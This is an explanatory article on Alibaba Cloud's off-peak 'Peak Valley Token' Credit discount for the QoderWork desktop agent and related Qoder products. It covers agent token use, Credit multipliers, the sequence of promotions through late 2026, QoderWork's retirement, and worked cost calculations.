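# Alibaba Cloud's off-peak token discount for QoderWork

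## What is QoderWork, and how do its users pay for AI?

QoderWork is a desktop AI agent from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An agent is an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks by repeatedly calling a language model and software tools. Users install QoderWork on a Mac or Windows computer, authorise it to open certain folders, and describe in ordinary language the result they want, such as a slide deck or a photo library sorted by date and place. QoderWork then works through their files and applications to produce it.

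In June 2026 Alibaba Cloud began charging less for such work between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time, as the Chinese news site DoNews reported in *阿里云推“峰谷 Token”* (2026). Alibaba named the scheme Peak Valley Token (峰谷Token), after Chinese electricity tariffs that charge more at times of high demand. QoderWork's users pay for a subscription that supplies Credits, and each task uses up Credits according to how much text the AI models process. During the discount hours, the same amount of text uses up fewer Credits.

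### An office agent in a family of coding tools

QoderWork grew out of Qoder, a platform for "agentic coding", in which programmers delegate whole pieces of software development to an AI agent. Alibaba (2025) introduced Qoder on 21 August 2025. On 30 January 2026, Qoder (2026) announced QoderWork as its first desktop agent and a way to bring the same technology to office work. Ding Yu, the head of Qoder, argued that most work happens on the desktop and that AI should be available there rather than in a chat window.

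At first, QoderWork was available only to invited users, and only on a Mac. A Windows version followed on 2 March, according to Qoder's release notes, and a day later Alibaba opened the program to everyone, as CnTechPost reported in *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026). New functions followed almost weekly, including two that are relevant to a night-time discount. Since 18 March, users have been able to schedule tasks, so a job set up in the afternoon can start overnight. Since 26 March, they have also been able to send QoderWork instructions from chat applications such as DingTalk and Feishu while away from the computer.

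The other Qoder products mostly serve programmers. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Qoder 1.0 to automate software development with AI agents* (2026) lists Qoder IDE (a code editor), Qoder CLI (the agent in a text terminal), a plugin for the JetBrains editors, Qoder Mobile, QoderWork, and QoderWake, which creates "digital employees" for ongoing duties. QoderWork users sign in with an ordinary Qoder account and, according to Qoder's documentation, draw on the same balance of Credits as the coding tools. By November 2026, Qoder's product overview no longer included QoderWork, and Qoder let users import their QoderWork tasks into its main application.

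DoNews reported that QoderWork alone had more than 5 million users worldwide, but that figure covers the whole Qoder family, and QoderWork's share of it is unknown. In May, CnTechPost had already given the same figure for Qoder as a whole, counted from August 2025, and Alibaba Cloud's *2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* also attributes it to the Qoder platform, nine months after launch. QoderWork had then been open to the public for about ten weeks. A notice at the foot of the DoNews item says that an AI model generated the text automatically, which may explain the error.

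### What happens when an agent writes a report

Qoder's launch announcement describes a typical job in which a user asks QoderWork to analyse an Excel sales file, identify the best-selling products and the declining regions, draw charts, and produce a report and a presentation. Suppose the sales figures are in a folder of twelve monthly spreadsheets.

QoderWork first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, then sends it to a language model. The model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, which providers also use to meter usage. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes tokens more exactly as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. Software translates the prompt into input tokens, the model generates output tokens one after another, and software translates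 those back into text. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, as distinct from training the model.

The model can't write the report yet because the prompt contains no sales figures, so its first response is a request for a tool, perhaps one that lists the files in the folder. QoderWork runs the tool on the user's computer, adds the list of files to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then requests the January spreadsheet, and in a later response it writes a short script to merge all twelve. If the script fails because the March file labels a column differently, QoderWork adds the error message to the prompt, and the next response contains a corrected script. The model produces the charts, text and slides in the same way. The task ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool request.

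According to Qoder, its command-line agent plans the next step, calls a tool, adds the result to the context, and repeats until it completes the task, the user interrupts it, or it reaches a turn limit. Bolin describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in much the same way and notes that a single user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The number of calls is only half of the reason why agents use so many tokens. The other half is that every call carries the accumulated record of the earlier ones, a point that GitHub also makes in its documentation for Copilot CLI, a rival agent. The file list that QoderWork obtained in the first step travels to the model again in the second step, the third and the twentieth. If the first prompt has *p* tokens, each step adds *d* tokens and the task takes *n* calls, then the model receives

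*np* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Take some invented round numbers: a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step. A chatbot that answers one question in one call receives 5,000 input tokens. An agent that makes 20 calls receives 480,000, or 96 times as many. With 40 calls the total reaches 1.76 million, so a task with twice the steps needs almost four times the input.

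Providers can slow this growth. Because each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one, a server can save and reuse the computation for the repeated part. Bolin calls this prompt caching and says that, when it works, the cost of running the model rises in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square. It fails if the beginning of the prompt changes, for instance when the user switches models partway through. An agent can also replace a long history with a summary. QoderWork does this automatically, and since June users have also been able to do it with a button. In April, Qoder added an indicator that shows how full the context is, and advised users to start a new task when it fills up to save Credits.

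According to Qoder's documentation, QoderWork handles files on the user's machine but sends the text that the AI needs to understand and carry out the task to the language model's provider. In the example, the laptop merges the spreadsheets and saves the slides, while inference runs on remote servers. Qoder's marketing can give the impression that all the work happens locally. The launch announcement contrasts QoderWork with tools that route tasks through remote servers, and in the March release notes Qoder promises that sensitive data never leaves the device. Because the provider's servers can be busy at some hours and idle at others, a lower night rate makes sense even for a desktop agent.

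### From tokens to Credits

Qoder charges its subscribers in Credits rather than billing them directly for tokens. According to Qoder's *Credits*, a Credit measures the computing resources that Qoder products use to perform a task. Only successful model calls deduct Credits, and the amount depends on the model and the total number of input and output tokens.

The same guide gives estimates based on users' past activity instead of a rate per token. The median question to the code editor in "Ask" mode, which resembles a chat, uses about 3 or 4 Credits, depending on the size of the model's context window (the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call). The median request in "Agent" mode uses about 7 to 12, or two to three times as much, far below the 96-fold difference in the invented example. Caching probably explains part of the gap. A programmer's question may also include a lot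 of code, which raises the Credits used in a chat, and the median doesn't show how many Credits the longest tasks use. The agent mode of the main Qoder application, which handles larger assignments, uses an estimated 50 Credits or so per request.

For QoderWork itself, Alibaba Cloud's *AI That Delivers Results* gives ranges by type of task:

| Type of task | Examples | Credits per task |
|---|---|---|
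| On-demand | Quick briefs, meeting notes | 5–10 |
| Tactical content | Investor decks, performance reports | 15–30 |
| Strategic work | Full market analyses, strategic proposals | 40–80 |

The sales report would fall in the middle row. These numbers are all the seller's estimates, and a user learns the actual cost of a task only after running it.

Qoder scales the Credit charge for each model by a factor called the Credits multiplier. In an example from Qoder's guide to its command-line agent, a task that uses 10 Credits at a multiplier of 1.0x would use about 16 on the "Ultimate" tier, at 1.6x, and about 3 on the "Efficient" tier, at 0.3x. The final deduction also depends on the length of the input and output, cache hits, the number of tool calls and the "thinking effort", a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.

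The illustration assumes that every model needs the same amount of text to finish the job, but real models differ. In the invented example, doubling the calls from 20 to 40 multiplied the input tokens by about 3.7. If Credits were exactly proportional to those tokens, with no savings from caching, a weak model at 0.3x that needed twice as many calls would cost slightly more than a strong one at 1.0x. A time-of-day discount avoids this problem because the user can keep the same model and just run it at a different hour.

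Multipliers also differ between products and change over time. The command-line guide lists "Auto", which picks a model automatically, at about 1.0x. In its November 2026 guide to the main Qoder application, Qoder lists it at about 0.3x and tells users to rely on the figure shown beside the model's name before they send a task. QoderWork began displaying multipliers on 18 June 2026, five days before the release that introduced off-peak discounts. The night discount is a lower multiplier on certain models. In a press release that July, Qoder (2026) applied it to Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus, two of Alibaba's own language models.

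### Where the Credits come from

Most individual users get Credits through a monthly subscription. According to Qoder, paid plans in November 2026 provided 1,000 to 20,000 Credits a month, at prices from 10 to 200 US dollars. Unused plan Credits expire at the end of the billing period. Subscribers who run out can move to a larger plan, buy a one-time Credit Pack of extra Credits that last a month, or use free basic models, which have daily and monthly limits. The system spends the Credits closest to expiry first.

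A lower multiplier at night therefore makes a subscriber's allowance last longer but does not reduce the monthly fee. It saves money for subscribers who would otherwise buy a Credit Pack or a bigger plan. Those whose Credits lapse unused every month save nothing, though they might take on work that had seemed too expensive before. Businesses account for more than 70% of Qoder's revenue, according to Alibaba Cloud. In a business, the employee who decides when to run a task is usually not the person who pays for the Credits.

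### Two versions, two kinds of Credit

Alibaba sells these products in two versions, Qoder internationally and Qoder CN in mainland China. Alibaba Cloud's *Qoder CN (formerly Lingma) Personal Edition upgrade* identifies Qoder CN as the successor to an earlier coding assistant. Qoder CN includes its own QoderWork CN, and payment appears to work similarly in both versions. Alibaba Cloud's *Credits*, which sets out the rules in force in China since 20 May 2026, also defines a Credit by the computing resources a task consumes, and allows individual subscribers to spend one balance across QoderWork CN and the coding tools.

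Alibaba Cloud states that the two versions have different pricing, that their Credits are not equivalent and that users cannot exchange one kind for the other. A Qoder subscriber cannspend Qoder Credits in QoderWork CN, and 20 Credits in a Chinese review may not be worth the same as 20 Credits in Qoder's English documentation. Percentages are safer to compare, because a task that costs half as many Credits at night is half price in either version.

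## What did Alibaba announce, and how have the terms changed?

Alibaba announced its night discount separately to international and Chinese users. On Tuesday 23 June 2026, it told international users on X that two of its Qwen models would cost less on Qoder between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time, as Shen reported in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (2026). It launched the discount in China that evening as Peak Valley Token, according to *阿里QoderWork推“峰谷Token”*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Other Chinese outlets reported the launch the next day.

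### The terms at launch

第一财经's *阿里云：QoderWork推出“峰谷Token” 错峰使用Qwen3.7低至2折* (2026) briefly covers the Chinese announcement. The discount applies automatically to work that the agent runs at night in QoderWork, Qoder Desktop, Qoder CLI and other Qoder products. Alibaba suggested that users set up a scheduled task during the day or give the agent a long assignment just before bed. In both cases, the agent would work through the night, using 20% to 40% of the Credits that the same work would use by day, and the user would check the result in the morning.

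The advertised price was "2折". Chinese sellers quote discounts as the tenths of the price the customer still pays, so 2折 means 80% off, not 20% off. Only Qwen3.7-Max, the larger of the two models, got this rate. Qwen3.7-Plus dropped to 40% of its price, which explains the range in the announcement. Qoder's Credits multiplier fell at night from 0.5x to 0.1x for Max and from 0.1x to 0.04x for Plus, so Max at night had the same multiplier as Plus during the day.

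Reports differ on which products the discount covered in mainland China. Shen mentions only QoderWork there, but the Chinese reports also name Qoder Desktop and the command-line agent.

Qoder (2026) lists the remaining conditions in its terms, which it has updated with each change. The discount requires a paid plan or a Pro Trial, the 14-day trial with 300 Credits that new users receive when they first log in. People on the free Community plan don't qualify, and neither do subscribers who have run out of Credits. The discount works the same way on weekends and public holidays. Qoder states that the model, its reasoning and its context length are the same at night, and that the discount changes only the number of Credits used.

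The rate depends on when each request goes to the model. If an agent calls the model from 21:30 to 23:00, the day rate would presumably apply until 22:00 and the night rate afterwards. By November 2026, Qoder had also set a shorter discount window for Service Accounts, which are usually accounts for software rather than people. It runs from 17:00 to 23:00 UTC, or 01:00 to 07:00 in Beijing.

### The stated reasons

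Alibaba said more about how to use the discount than about why it was offering one. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云QoderWork推“峰谷Token”夜间折扣，Qwen3.7-Max低至2折* (2026) lists two aims, lowering users' costs and allocating computing power better, but does not attribute them to anyone at Alibaba. In the July press release, Ding Yu, whom it calls Qoder's founder, explained that agents now run for hours at a time, so a task's cost depends on when it runs as well as how much it does. By this account, off-peak pricing gives developers another way to plan long jobs, but the account does not explain what Alibaba gains.

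Qoder came closer to explaining the discount in its terms for two later models. In July it offered a discount to help users "make the most of off-peak compute hours", and in August it referred to "low-traffic hours". Both phrases imply that its servers get less use at night.

The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber presented the scheme as a response to growing demand. Its headline, *Alibaba'dan yapay zekânın artan yükü için yeni çözüm*, calls the scheme a new solution for AI's increasing load. Neither the June announcement nor the July press release mentions a rising load or a shortage of computing power. Low use at night wouldn't prove a shortage either, since a provider with idle machines at night can still have enough during the day.

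### The offers that came before

The night discount replaced two more generous offers, which had ended the day before. From 26 May, subscribers to the Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams plans could use Qwen3.7-Max at half price at any hour, in both QoderWork and the coding tools. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max at Half Price* (2026) also promised newly registered trial users 100 free calls to the model each day.

On 1 June, Qoder raised the free allowance to 200 calls a day and extended it to all users, including those who had never paid (*Qwen3.7-Max*, 2026). In China this offer covered QoderWork and Qoder CLI. Subscribers who used up their 200 calls paid half price for further calls. Both offers ended at midnight, Singapore time, on 22 June.

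An agent calls the model several times per task. In August, Qoder estimated that 800 free calls to a later model would cover about 80 tasks, or about ten calls per task. At that rate, the June allowance of 200 calls a day would have covered about 20 tasks, which is probably more than most office users need in a day.

For light users, the discount came with a price rise. On 22 June they could run Qwen3.7-Max free at any hour. Two days later they paid Credits at every hour, with a lower rate at night that was not available on the free plan. For subscribers who regularly went past 200 calls, the multiplier went from 0.25x at all hours to 0.1x at night and 0.5x by day.

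The full daytime price lasted only two days. On 25 June Qoder brought back the half-price rate for regular hours and kept it until 3 August. The multiplier for Qwen3.7-Max therefore changed four times in just over three months:

| Period in 2026 | By day | At night | Night rate as a share of day rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 22 June | 0.25x | 0.25x | 100% |
| 23 and 24 June | 0.5x | 0.1x | 20% |
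| 25 June to 2 August | 0.25x | 0.1x | 40% |
| 3 August to 30 September | 0.5x | 0.1x | 20% |
| From 1 October | 0.5x | 0.5x | 100% |

Alibaba said night work would use as little as 20% of the daytime Credits, which was accurate at the time. A day later, the claim was out of date for users of the international version, because both Qwen3.7 models then cost 40% of their daytime rate at night. Waiting until 22:00 now saved these users less, although the night price had not gone up.

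### July: a press release and a second product

Qoder issued its international press release on 2 July, nine days after the discount began, but presented the scheme as new that day. It gave the hours in UTC, confirmed that QoderWork was among the products covered, and advertised the half-price day rate and the night rate as a single offer. It suggested that developers schedule overnight batches or run agents during the working day, since the discount hours coincide with office hours in much of the Americas.

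On the same day, Alibaba Cloud introduced a "Night Plan" with nearly identical terms for Meoo (秒悟), another of its AI products. According to 第一财经's *阿里云：秒悟Meoo上线Night Plan* (2026), users who started a conversation on Meoo's website with an eligible model during the same hours would automatically pay an off-peak price, starting at 20% of the normal price for Qwen3.7-Max and 40% for Qwen3.7-Plus. The matching hours, models and percentages suggest that Alibaba Cloud set the night rate for its Qwen models as a group, and that QoderWork was the first product in which it advertised that rate in China.

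### One discount becomes a series

After July, Qoder applied the off-peak rate to one model after another, usually for a limited period. The table combines the dates from Qoder's list of programmes with the multipliers from its terms for each model. Dates with a published hour are in UTC.

| Model or tier | Hours | Start (2026) | End (2026) | Standard multiplier | Discounted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
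| Qwen3.7-Max | Off-peak | 23 June | 30 September | 0.5x | 0.1x |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Off-peak | 23 June | 22 October | 0.1x | 0.04x |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Regular | 25 June | 3 August | 0.5x | 0.25x |
| GLM-5.2 | Off-peak | 14 July | 26 August | 0.6x | Not listed |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Off-peak | 19 July | 3 August | 0.5x | 0.01x |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Regular | 19 July | 3 August | 0.5x | 0.05x |
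| Qwen3.8-Max | Off-peak | 3 August | 4 September | 0.5x | 0.25x |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Off-peak | 4 September | None announced | 0.5x | 0.2x |
| Ultimate tier, phase 1 | Off-peak | 14 October | 31 October | 2x | 0.4x |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Off-peak | 6 November | None announced | 0.1x | 0.04x |
| Ultimate tier, phase 2 | Off-peak | 6 November | 30 November | 2x | 0.4x |

All the models Qoder names in the table are Alibaba's Qwen models except GLM-5.2, which comes from Zhipu AI. Three weeks earlier, Shen had listed Zhipu among the rivals that Alibaba was trying to undercut. GLM-5.2's inclusion means that the discount was not purely a way to promote Qwen.

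The largest discount was on a preview version of Qwen3.8-Max. For about two weeks, Qoder (2026) charged 0.05x for it by day and 0.01x at night, or 98% off the standard rate. Even the day rate was half of what Qwen3.7-Max cost at night, so using the preview during the day saved more Credits than waiting until 22:00 to use Qwen3.7-Max. However, QoderWork was not on the list of eligible products.

Qoder ended these rates when it launched the finished Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. The day multiplier rose to the full 0.5x and the night multiplier to 0.25x. Qoder (2026) also gave 800 free calls to new users and recent subscribers on individual plans, and 2,000 more to anyone who bought a plan or a resource pack, all to be claimed by 3 September. The free calls worked at any hour and Qoder deducted them before any Credits, so users had no reason to work at night until the calls ran out. On 4 September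 Qoder increased the night discount on Qwen3.8-Max from 50% to 60%, which cut the multiplier to 0.2x.

That was still twice the night rate for Qwen3.7-Max, and the cheaper option disappeared on 30 September. A subscriber who always used Alibaba's newest finished flagship paid 0.1x at night in June, 0.25x in August and 0.2x from September. The newer model may have been worth the higher rate, but the night discount on the flagship fell from 80% to 60%.

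In October, Alibaba Cloud discounted a tier for the first time. A tier is a service level that a user can choose instead of a named model. The discounted tier, "Ultimate", is an expensive one, with a standard multiplier of 2x. At 80% off, its night multiplier was 0.4x, slightly lower than the daytime multiplier for Qwen3.8-Max. The offer ran for two and a half weeks, lapsed for six days and then returned for most of November. Qwen3.8-Flash had been free until the hour its discount began, so even the discounted night rate was a price increase for its users.

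Qoder reserves the right to change or end any of these discounts at any time, but it has promised advance notice for the two without an end date.

### The new Qoder and the end of QoderWork

While Qoder was changing its discounts, Alibaba was also replacing QoderWork, the product under whose name it had announced them. On 21 July, according to DoNews' *千问办公*, news emerged that Alibaba planned to merge QoderWork with two other agents, Wukong and MuleRun, into Qianwen Office (千问办公). Qianwen is the Chinese name for Qwen. QoderWork would be the foundation, and Chen Yusen, the new chief executive of Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk, would lead the project. Paid plans for Qianwen's office assistant followed on 11 August. The international version, QwenWork, opened for public testing later that month, as 香港商報's *阿里「千問辦公」國際版QwenWork開啟公測* (2026) reported on 26 August.

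QoderWork's development had slowed by then. In late August, the newest version in Qoder's release notes was still 0.9.12, a set of small fixes from 15 July.

On 27 August Alibaba launched a second possible successor, a new desktop application called Qoder. In the release notes, Qoder (2026) describes it as "an agentic coding platform for everyone" and reports more than 6 million users across Qoder worldwide. According to 智东西's *阿里全新Qoder上线！终于让编程能力外溢了* (2026), it serves professional programmers as well as people in product management, design, operations and data work. The application has a coding mode and a general mode, and in general mode users never have to look at the code that the agent writes for them. According to 钛媒体's *新Qoder“不止于编程”，阿里AI办公赛马又起*, the slogan on the welcome screen used to describe a programming platform and now reads "not only programming".

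At Alibaba's cloud conference in September, Qoder manager Zhang Liaoyuan said that over 30% of Qoder's users were not professional developers and that more than half of all tasks did not directly involve writing code.

At launch, Qoder also made two five-day offers. Individual users could claim 500 Credits a day for Qwen models, with each batch valid for 24 hours, and businesses got 50% off the same models. For a business using Qwen3.8-Max, this made the day rate equal to the night rate then in effect, unless the business and off-peak discounts could be combined. An update on launch day added the original and discounted multipliers to the menu where users choose a model, so they could see the current discount before starting a task.

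Alibaba Cloud published the notice of QoderWork's closure on 8 September. 象先志 (2026), in *Qoder背后，阿里云的应用难题*, gives its main terms. QoderWork will wind down gradually and close for good on 5 September 2027, almost a year after the notice. In the meantime, Alibaba Cloud recommends one of two replacements, depending on the user's work:

| | New Qoder | Qianwen Office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for | Development, testing, design, product work | Documents, data analysis, research, web pages |
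| Account | Existing account continues | New registration |
| Subscription | Existing plan continues | Refund, then a new purchase |
| Credits | Remain usable | Not transferable |
| What users can import | Task records, skills, memories | Chat records, skills, scheduled tasks |

象先志 doubts that the recommendation reflects a real difference in what the two products can do. Alibaba Cloud wanted to send tasks such as making web pages to Qianwen Office, but ten days after the notice Qoder gained a tool for building and publishing websites and an editor for PowerPoint files. The sales report from the earlier example, with its spreadsheets, charts and slides, would count as office work under the notice, but the new Qoder could probably produce it too. The clearer difference is that users who move to Qoder keep their subscription, while those who move to Qianwen Office have to get a refund and buy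 a new one, and businesses also have to transfer their organisation's data separately.

The notice may not apply in the same way outside China. In late October, the product announcements in Qoder's English documentation mentioned the retirement of one of the code editor's windows and the removal of a model tier, but not the closure of QoderWork. The new Qoder's import tool also accepts scheduled tasks, so users could move an overnight job across instead of recreating it.

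### What remains in December 2026

The original Peak Valley Token rates have ended. Qwen3.7-Max lost its night discount on 30 September, and Qwen3.7-Plus lost its own on 22 October, four months after the launch. Under the terms Qoder published in November, two discounts continue into December: Qwen3.8-Max at 0.2x and Qwen3.8-Flash at 0.04x, each 60% below its standard rate. The offer on the Ultimate tier was due to expire on 30 November, which would return the tier to 2x at all hours.

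Qwen4-Max has no night rate under those terms, because it is not among the discounted models and Qoder charges the standard multiplier for any model it does not list. But the terms date from early November, when Qwen4 was just reaching Alibaba's products. In September the company was still reporting on its training, and 钛媒体's *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？* covered Qianwen Office's switch to it on 12 November. Qoder gave the preview and finished versions of Qwen3.8-Max a night discount from the first day, so it could well have done the same for Qwen4-Max since then.

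QoderWork users who moved to the new Qoder kept their plans and can use the current night rates, at least in the international version. Chinese users may benefit less, because Qoder's August terms limited the Qwen3.8-Max discount to the international site. For users who chose Qianwen Office, Qoder Credits and the discount did not carry over, so any night rate would have to come from Qianwen Office's own price list.

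Remaining QoderWork users can keep using it until September 2027, but they no longer appear to get a discount at night. By November, Qoder had dropped QoderWork from its list of eligible products. It is unclear exactly when the lower rate ended, but it can't have outlasted the Qwen3.7-Plus offer in October unless QoderWork received one of the newer discounts without being listed.

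## What does a task cost by day and by night?

A task's price in Credits depends on its size and on the multiplier of the chosen model at the hour when it runs:

Credits charged = use at 1.0x × Credits multiplier

Qoder's *Model*, part of the guide to its command-line agent, gives the example of "a moderately complex coding task" that takes 10 Credits at about 1.0x. On Qwen3.7-Max, that task cost 5 Credits at the standard rate of 0.5x, 2.5 Credits at the half-price day rate and 1 Credit at night. On Qwen3.7-Plus, it cost 1 Credit by day and 0.4 at night.

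One row of Qoder's table does not follow the formula. It lists 20 Credits for the Ultimate tier at 1.6x, but the formula gives 16. This is probably an error, since Qoder's November guide lists the same 20 Credits with a 2x multiplier.

Alibaba Cloud estimates that QoderWork tasks like the sales report in the earlier example use 15 to 30 Credits, but it does not specify which multiplier this estimate assumes. If it assumes 1.0x, the rate listed on the same page for automatic model choice, the report would use 7.5 to 15 Credits on Qwen3.7-Max at the standard rate and 1.5 to 3 at night. A full market analysis would use 20 to 40 Credits by day and 4 to 8 at night.

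### Prices in dollars and yuan

A task's cost in money depends on the price per Credit, which varies with where the user gets the Credits. The table combines the later price lists from Qoder and Alibaba Cloud's *Billing Description* with the Teams price Qoder set in April.

| Monthly plan or pack | Qoder | Qoder CN |
|---|---|---|
| Lite | $10 for 1,000 Credits | Not offered |
| Pro | $20 for 2,000 | 59 yuan for 2,000 |
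| Pro+ | $60 for 6,000 | 169 yuan for 6,000 |
| Ultra | $200 for 20,000 | 559 yuan for 20,000 |
| Teams, per user | $40 for 3,000 | 99 yuan for 3,000 |
| Extra Credits for individuals | $20 for 1,500 | 40 yuan for 1,000 |

Alibaba Cloud's *Billing*, an older Chinese price list, shows 60,000 Credits a month for Pro+, almost certainly a misprint for 6,000. The newer list shows 6,000 at the same price of 169 yuan, and 60,000 would be 30 times the Credits of Pro for less than three times the price.

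Every individual Qoder plan works out at exactly one US cent per Credit. A promotion that ran from September 2025 to 30 April 2026 halved that price for Pro, Pro+ and Ultra. The night discount began less than two months after the promotion ended, although existing subscribers paid the full price only from their next renewal.

Extra Credits cost more than plan Credits. In its April notice, Qoder set their standard price at $20 per 1,000, while Qoder's *Pricing*, a later list, offers 1,500 for the same money. For the reference task on Qwen3.7-Max, the possible prices are:

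| | Standard day rate | Half-price day rate | Night rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits charged | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cost in plan Credits | 5 cents | 2.5 cents | 1 cent |
| Cost in extra Credits, $20 per 1,000 | 10 cents | 5 cents | 2 cents |
| Cost in extra Credits, $20 per 1,500 | 6.7 cents | 3.3 cents | 1.3 cents |
| Tasks that a Pro plan covers per month | 400 | 800 | 2,000 |

Waiting until 22:00 saves a few cents on one such task, so the discount matters mainly for large or frequent jobs. If a market analysis that uses 60 Credits at 1.0x ran daily for 30 days, it would take 900 Credits at the standard rate, almost half of a Pro subscriber's allowance, and 180 at night.

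The calculation is less certain for mainland China. Alibaba Cloud's *Model selection* lists the same models for QoderWork CN as the international guide does, but without multipliers. The percentages in the Chinese announcement match the international multipliers, so the relative saving was the same even if the multipliers differed. If the multipliers were also the same, and a comparable task used 10 Chinese Credits at 1.0x, it would have cost 0.20 yuan by day and 0.04 yuan at night in extra Credits. These amounts can't be compared with the dollar prices because the two kinds of Credit differ.

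### How much a user saves by moving some of the work

Few users can do all their work at night. Suppose a user's tasks would use *W* Credits a month at 1.0x, and a share *s* of that use takes place during off-peak hours. With a day multiplier *a* and a night multiplier *b*, the monthly charge is

*W* × [(1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × *b*]

Doing everything by day would cost *W* × *a*. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the new bill as a fraction of the daytime bill:

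1 − *s* × (1 − *b*/*a*)

The night rate *b* for Qwen3.7-Max was 0.1x. Moving a share *s* of the work to the night reduces the bill to 1 − 0.8*s* of its daytime level at the standard day rate of 0.5x, or to 1 − 0.6*s* at the half-price day rate of 0.25x. A user who moves 60% of the work would pay 52% of the daytime bill in the first case and 64% in the second.

Moving work to the night saves a smaller percentage at the half-price rate, but the bill is also smaller. If the month's work uses 100 Credits at 1.0x, moving 60% of it to the night reduces the charge from 50 Credits to 26 at the standard day rate (48%), and from 25 to 16 at the half-price rate (36%).

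The share *s* measures use, so it can differ a lot from the share of tasks. A user might run nine short briefs by day, at 5 Credits each, and one market analysis at night, at 55 Credits. The analysis is only a tenth of the tasks but 55% of the use, and running it at night cuts the bill by 44% compared with running everything at the standard day rate. Moving one long scheduled job to the night can therefore save more than moving many small ones.

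For subscribers who had been paying 0.25x for Qwen3.7-Max under the earlier half-price offer, the rate fell by 60% at night, less than the advertised 80%, and doubled during the day.

Such a subscriber's average multiplier under the new terms was 0.5 − 0.4*s*, which equals the old 0.25 when *s* is 62.5%. Anyone who did less than that share of their work at night paid more than under the old offer. A user who moved 60% to the night, for example, paid an average of 0.26x. Qoder restored the half-price day rate after two days, so this mattered little in June, but it applied again from August, when the full day rate came back.

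### When using fewer Credits saves no money

Subscribers buy Credits in fixed amounts that expire, so using fewer Credits does not always lower the bill. A Pro subscriber whose daytime work on Qwen3.7-Max uses 2,600 Credits a month at the standard rate pays $40 in total for the plan, which covers 2,000 Credits, and an extra pack of 1,500. Moving 30% of the work to the night reduces the total to 1,976 Credits, so the subscriber no longer needs the pack and saves $20.

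Moving 60% of the work reduces the charge to 1,352 Credits but saves the same $20, because the leftover Credits expire. To save more, the subscriber would have to move about 77% of the work to bring the total below 1,000 Credits, then switch to the Lite plan, which offers only a selection of models. The Chinese version has the same limitation. According to Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ*, unused plan Credits do not roll over, and the allowance resets each month on the date of purchase.

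The discount ends when the user runs out of Credits, which is a particular problem overnight because a sleeping user cannot buy more. In the Chinese version, the user then loses Agent mode and has only a basic model with limited functions such as code completion. In the new Qoder application, a new task can default to a free model if one is available, but existing tasks do not switch automatically. A job that uses the last Credits at three in the morning would probably stall until the user got up.

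A failed task wastes fewer Credits at night than by day. An agent can use Credits on successful model calls and still produce a useless report. If a night run of the reference task on Qwen3.7-Max fails and the user repeats it the next morning at the standard rate, the two runs cost 6 Credits, compared with 5 for a single daytime run. As long as the daytime run works, trying at night first saves Credits on average if fewer than 80% of night runs fail. QoderWork also limits waste by stopping a task when it detects that the AI is stuck in a loop.

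Qoder's *Model Selection* advises QoderWork users to run a complete workflow once before scheduling it, so that they know how many Credits it needs. A daytime test on Qwen3.7-Max at the standard rate would use five times as many Credits as the same job at night.

The discount also covered only two of the five QoderWork choices listed in the same guide, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus. It did not cover Premium, Advanced or Standard. Qoder suggests starting a task with Standard, switching to Premium for the difficult analysis and returning to Standard for the formatting, so a user who followed that advice at night would have got no discount.

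A user who selects Qwen3.7-Max may still pay for other models. In the terms of its June free-call offer, Qoder warned that some functions the model did not support could involve other paid models. If eligible models account for a share *e* of the daytime bill, and the user moves a share *s* of the work on those models to the night, the bill falls to 1 − 0.8*es* of its original level. If half the bill is for eligible models and 60% of that work moves to the night, the user would pay 76% of the original bill.

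### Jobs that run past 22:00 or 08:00

Qoder's terms offer the discount to users who "make requests during the applicable window", but do not mention jobs that run past the start or end of that window. Qoder's documentation uses "request" in two senses. Its guide to Credits gives estimates per "User Request", which can involve many model calls. In the free-call offer, Qoder counted "model requests" and warned that pressing Enter once could use four of them.

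The rate could therefore depend on when the user sends the job, but it more likely depends on the time of each model call, because Qoder charges for those calls.

Under that reading, a job that starts before 22:00 and runs into the night costs less than one that starts at night and runs past 08:00, because an agent's later calls contain more text. In the invented example of an agent that makes 20 calls, the first ten contain 140,000 input tokens and the last ten contain 340,000. Suppose the whole job uses 10 Credits at 1.0x, in proportion to those tokens and with no savings from caching. On Qwen3.7-Max, with daytime calls charged at the standard day rate, the job would cost about 2.2 Credits if 22:00 fell after the tenth call, about 3.8 if 08:00 did, and 1 if it ran entirely at night.

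### What the alternatives cost

The value of the night rate also depends on the price of the option the user would otherwise have chosen, and those prices have changed too. The table compares the tiers in Qoder's command-line guide with those in its November guide to the main application. Some of the differences may arise because the guides cover different products rather than because prices changed over time.

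| Tier | Command-line guide | November guide |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | 1.0x | 0.3x |
| Performance, later called Fast | 1.1x | 0.6x |
| Ultimate | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| Efficient | 0.3x | 0.1x, temporarily free for paid users |

At the older rates, a user could cut the cost of the reference task from 10 Credits to 1 by switching from Auto to Qwen3.7-Max and waiting until night. By November, Auto cost 3 Credits at any hour, and Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model that still had its own night discount, cost 2 at night. Changing both the model and the hour now saved 1 Credit instead of 9. For simple work, subscribers could use Efficient at no charge, even during the day.

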